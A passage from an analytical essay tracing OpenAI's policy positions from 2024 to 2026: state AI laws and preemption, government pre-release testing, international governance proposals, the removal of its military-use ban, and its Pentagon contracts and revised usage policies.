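In 2025, OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position, and the critics' account fits this period best. Lapowsky writes that Altman has walked back his licensing proposal, which is consistent with his request to Congress in May 2025 for rules that would not slow the company down. That March, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration, in proposals for its AI Action Plan, for federal law to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In return, companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. OpenAI argued that burdensome state rules would help China. Preemption had also been part of the case against SB 1047, at least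 by implication, but in 2024 Kwon had asked for federal regulation to take the place of state regulation. The 2025 proposal would have replaced state requirements with mostly voluntary commitments.

The company also became rougher with its opponents. During a lawsuit over its restructuring, it subpoenaed several non-profits. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode. OpenAI demanded his communications with Elon Musk, including any about SB 53, a new California safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's supporters. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI said its lawyers, not Lehane, were responsible for them.

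California passed SB 53 anyway, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both require developers of advanced models to publish safety information and report incidents. Calvin says OpenAI worked to weaken both, while Lehane says it worked to improve SB 53. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* judged that the two laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences, with few penalties and little new liability. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interest group had engineered his decisions.

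By spring 2026 Lehane was calling OpenAI's work with the states "reverse federalism". The idea was that if several big states copied one another's laws, the result would amount to a national standard even if Congress did nothing. He told Politico that he had borrowed it from the industry's campaign on data privacy, which privacy advocates widely regarded as a giveaway to tech companies. He said OpenAI had stopped resisting because states like California were always going to regulate, and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

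OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 in Illinois is the best evidence against a purely cynical reading of its lobbying. The bill adds mandatory independent audits to the California and New York requirements. Calvin had expected the company to push for the same law without the audits, and he told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. By supporting outside audits, OpenAI returned to a proposal Altman had made at the 2023 hearing. It also made a concession, because it could probably have stayed quiet or asked Illinois to copy New York. Still, an auditor can report that a company broke its own safety rules but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

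OpenAI's public policy agenda, published on June 3, 2026, backs all three state laws and asks Congress for a federal framework. It still supports preemption, but only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place" and only for state laws on the same frontier risks. This position is much easier to defend than the 2025 request. Under the agenda, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI gave more detail the same day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the evaluator in this plan could not block a release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed giving the government that power, which put it closer to Altman's 2023 testimony on this point than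 OpenAI was.

OpenAI lists a readiness to "update our positions as we learn more" among its principles, which is general enough to cover any change. It was more specific in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules, though not licensing, and endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He thought states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. Kwon could have written the same about SB 1047 two years earlier. The jump in capabilities and the growing pressure from state legislators were both real, and both probably played a part.

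### Government access before release

Meanwhile, the government had started to control releases without any such law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up testing of frontier models. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One clause disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The cutoff lasted 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

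On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). About two weeks later, the administration allowed the broad launch.

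Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Because the framework is secret, he notes, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He argues at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works, that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created it, and that what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat to everyone else. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That denial is hard to reconcile with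 OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to a wider launch.

OpenAI was not necessarily hypocritical for disliking this process, since Altman had never proposed a secret one that could treat competitors differently. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, criticized both an "undefined federal process" and a patchwork of state laws, and asked for consistent, repeatable testing. OpenAI also wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to be in charge, whereas the White House had chosen the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). But OpenAI seems to have objected to more than the secrecy, because its own blueprint, published three weeks before the GPT-5.6 request, already left out the power to stop a release.

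### Global standards

OpenAI's international proposals have shrunk since 2023, though less than its licensing proposal. In its June 2026 agenda, the company supports US leadership in setting common international standards and suggests that policymakers begin considering "international governance bodies" to coordinate on risks, safeguards and security incidents. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had described an agency that could inspect projects and restrict them, but the agenda mentions neither power.

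Altman went a little further after meeting leaders at the G7 summit that month. He proposed in the Financial Times a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyze risks impartially and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. Lehane presented this as the global stage of the same plan, following the work with the states and Congress. The offer of access makes up for a weakness of the 2023 proposal, but an American-led forum would be less attractive to China, whose cooperation Lindsey Graham had called essential.

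In September Lehane revived part of the more drastic idea from 2023, a limit on the pace of progress. He wrote that OpenAI would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop", even if that slowed progress in capabilities. He did not say who would make that decision, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

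## The military-use policy and the Davos remarks

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. Six days later, Makanju defended the change in an interview at Davos. The change is one of the few company decisions she has explained publicly, though her role in making it is unclear.

### What OpenAI deleted

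The old rules dated from February 2023. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed 14 kinds of disallowed use, including malware and political campaigning. The military ban came under "activity that has high risk of physical harm".

| | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | no "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
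| Weapons | no "weapons development" | do not "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | no "military and warfare" | no mention |

The new rules also banned injuring others, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems. They were slightly stricter on weapons than the old rules because they covered use as well as development. But the deleted words were the ones most likely to exclude a customer simply because it was a military organization. A defense ministry that wanted help with its payroll had reason to think OpenAI would turn it away under the old text, but could go ahead under the new one.

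OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In its changelog entry for that day, it wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Intercept made the change public on January 12 in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporter that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but he said that the specific bans, including the one on weapons, applied to the military as to anyone else.

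In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and that the new policy was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions". So the company's first explanation, that it changed the policy for readability, was at best incomplete.

### The interview

Makanju spoke alongside Altman on January 16 at Bloomberg House at the World Economic Forum. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on security tools for open-source software. The work was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the competition, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping.

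She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, noted that she gave no further details about either project.

Makanju's main reason for the change was that OpenAI previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which she said many people thought ruled out uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". She also said OpenAI was updating its policies more broadly to fit new uses of ChatGPT and its other tools that it had not anticipated in the old rules. She said the bans on developing weapons, harming people and destroying property remained.

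The interviewer also asked whether the United States had requested limits on OpenAI's work with foreign militaries. Makanju said it had not, but that the company was focusing on American security agencies for now. A former Pentagon and White House official, she added that OpenAI had always thought democracies should "be in the lead" on AI.

### Testing her argument

Her case can be set out like this:

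1. The old policy in effect banned all military use.
2. A ban that broad excluded, or seemed to exclude, some uses that do good.
3. The remaining bans still exclude the military uses that OpenAI objects to.
4. Therefore OpenAI should drop the general ban and keep the specific ones.

The first premise is doubtful. OpenAI itself told The Register only that it was "not clear" whether the old policy allowed the DARPA work, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Axes Ban on Military Contracts, Reveals Deal With Pentagon*. The old policy listed military use as an example of physically dangerous activity, and fixing bugs in open-source software is not physically dangerous. OpenAI had also announced its part in the DARPA competition in August 2023, five months before it changed the rule. Either the company thought the old policy permitted the work, or it was breaking its own rules. The first explanation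 seems more likely, and if it is right, deleting the ban looks less necessary.

The second premise is much stronger. The critics quoted in The Intercept worried about other uses, and it would be odd to object to either of Makanju's examples.

But OpenAI could have allowed both of them by keeping the ban and adding narrow exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and health care. Makanju's second reason suggests the reply that a company cannot list every good military use in advance and would have to rewrite the policy for each new one. That is a fair objection to a fixed list, but OpenAI could also have banned military use unless it gave permission. It later adopted a very similar rule. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". That option was presumably available in January 2024 too, so her argument supports changing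 the old ban more than deleting it.

The third premise matters most, and Makanju did not argue for it in her reported remarks. She said the other bans remained, but that doesn't show they were enough.

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model 400 intercepted messages and asks which buildings they mention most often. A planner picks a target from the answer, and a pilot bombs it. The model has not developed a weapon, and saying that it used one would be a stretch. Whether the analyst used it to harm others depends on how broadly the rule is read. If the rule covers every contribution to a strike, it excludes a large part of military work, and deleting the general ban on military use changed little. If it covers only direct harm, it barely restrains a military headquarters. When The Intercept asked, OpenAI did not say which reading was correct.

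Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept at the time that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to those while claiming to have no part in weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers flagged the risks of military use, objected that the new policy stressed compliance with the law over safety. Much warfare is lawful, and she expected errors and bias in language models to add to civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the new wording was vague about enforcement. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the narrower rule could open a lucrative market for the company.

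OpenAI replied that its bans covered the harmful uses. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC San Diego, that the policy also prohibited "communications surveillance". That ban would probably rule out the 400 intercepted messages, but the analyst could do much the same with satellite photographs. The Intercept reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had already speculated openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts.

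The critics have the stronger argument, though they may have overrated the old ban. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform were a sign that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

Their central worry is no longer hypothetical. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's model is the same kind of tool as OpenAI's.

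### From drone defense to warfighting

OpenAI made its larger military deals after Makanju lost the policy role in August 2024. These deals are evidence about whether the distinction she drew could be maintained, not about her own conduct.

The position Makanju described at Davos held at first. On October 24, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a statement on national security that suggested using its models for scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents and studying civilian harm. The statement repeated the bans she had listed at Davos and said that two internal teams would review each proposed use. Most of the suggested uses were consistent with her interview, although the analyst choosing buildings would also want document summaries.

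On December 4, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense contractor. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software to protect US and allied personnel from drones and other aircraft, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The partnership's stated scope was limited to this defensive use.

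Protecting soldiers from drones is easier to defend than to reconcile with the policy's wording. The system was meant to help "detect, assess and respond to" threats in real time. If responding includes shooting a drone down, the system destroys property and is probably part of a weapon. OpenAI was now relying more on the purpose of the work than on the plain meaning of its bans.

The Defense Department contract of June 16, 2025 went further. It was worth up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed initially, and was expected to be completed in July 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2025). OpenAI emphasized administrative operations in its announcement, but the Pentagon wrote in its notice that the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025).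 OpenAI's usage policies still banned weapons development.

The Intercept later obtained contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed deals similar to OpenAI's, and all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts covered work including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Of these, only cybersecurity resembles the examples Makanju gave.

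### The 2026 agreement on classified use

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. OpenAI agreed in February for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon program that gives the military access to chatbots. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, so the model could still refuse some requests.

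Anthropic would not allow its model on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the decision in August.

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, as the dispute came to a head. It published the main terms a day later in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI set three red lines:

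- no mass domestic surveillance
- no directing of autonomous weapons
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring

OpenAI also kept control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around a model. It restricted the model to the cloud, so that it would not run directly on a drone, and said that staff with security clearances would stay involved.

The published contract is weaker than the red line on weapons. It says the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it does not cover cases where none of them does. OpenAI answered that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. It also said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at the time, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. This is a reasonable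 answer about autonomous weapons, but it does not address the analyst, because a model in the cloud can still suggest targets to people who then make the decision.

Critics did win a change on surveillance. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies can legally buy data about Americans from brokers, and that letting AI analyze enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. On March 2, OpenAI published new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, and said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

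It is still hard for outsiders to check any of this. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract and was asking the public to trust it. Six months later, its *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

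OpenAI's denial is plausible. Altman had told staff in February that the government would not force a model to do something it refused to do (Fortune, 2026). But the February 27 contract has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the clause, and the government blacked out that entire section's text.

The same contract lets OpenAI engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. In a letter to Amnesty International on May 12, OpenAI (2026) described its embedded staff as a safeguard because they would provide oversight. They may well do so, but they will also be there to make the system more useful to the people fighting. OpenAI said in the letter that if it found a violation, it would work with the Pentagon "to remediate". In February it had also said it could terminate the contract.

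### The rules now in force

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published principles for this work, which it called "an evolution in our approach". Under them, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it get closer scrutiny. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations either. OpenAI argued that the same operation can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, and that accountable governments should make the hard decisions about force. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles cover its existing Pentagon work and that the company supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

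At Davos, Makanju described harm as the limit, whereas the 2026 principles allow a model to help a military use force as long as people exercise judgment and answer for the result. The newer position is more candid about what armies do and directly covers the analyst's case. It also concedes most of what Suchman said in 2024.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, have a broader weapons ban than the 2024 version, covering "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". They also prohibit "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". But OpenAI may now grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", and it gives national security as an example. In 2024 Felix had said that the weapons ban applied to the military as it did to anyone else, but under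 the current rules OpenAI could exempt a military it approves.
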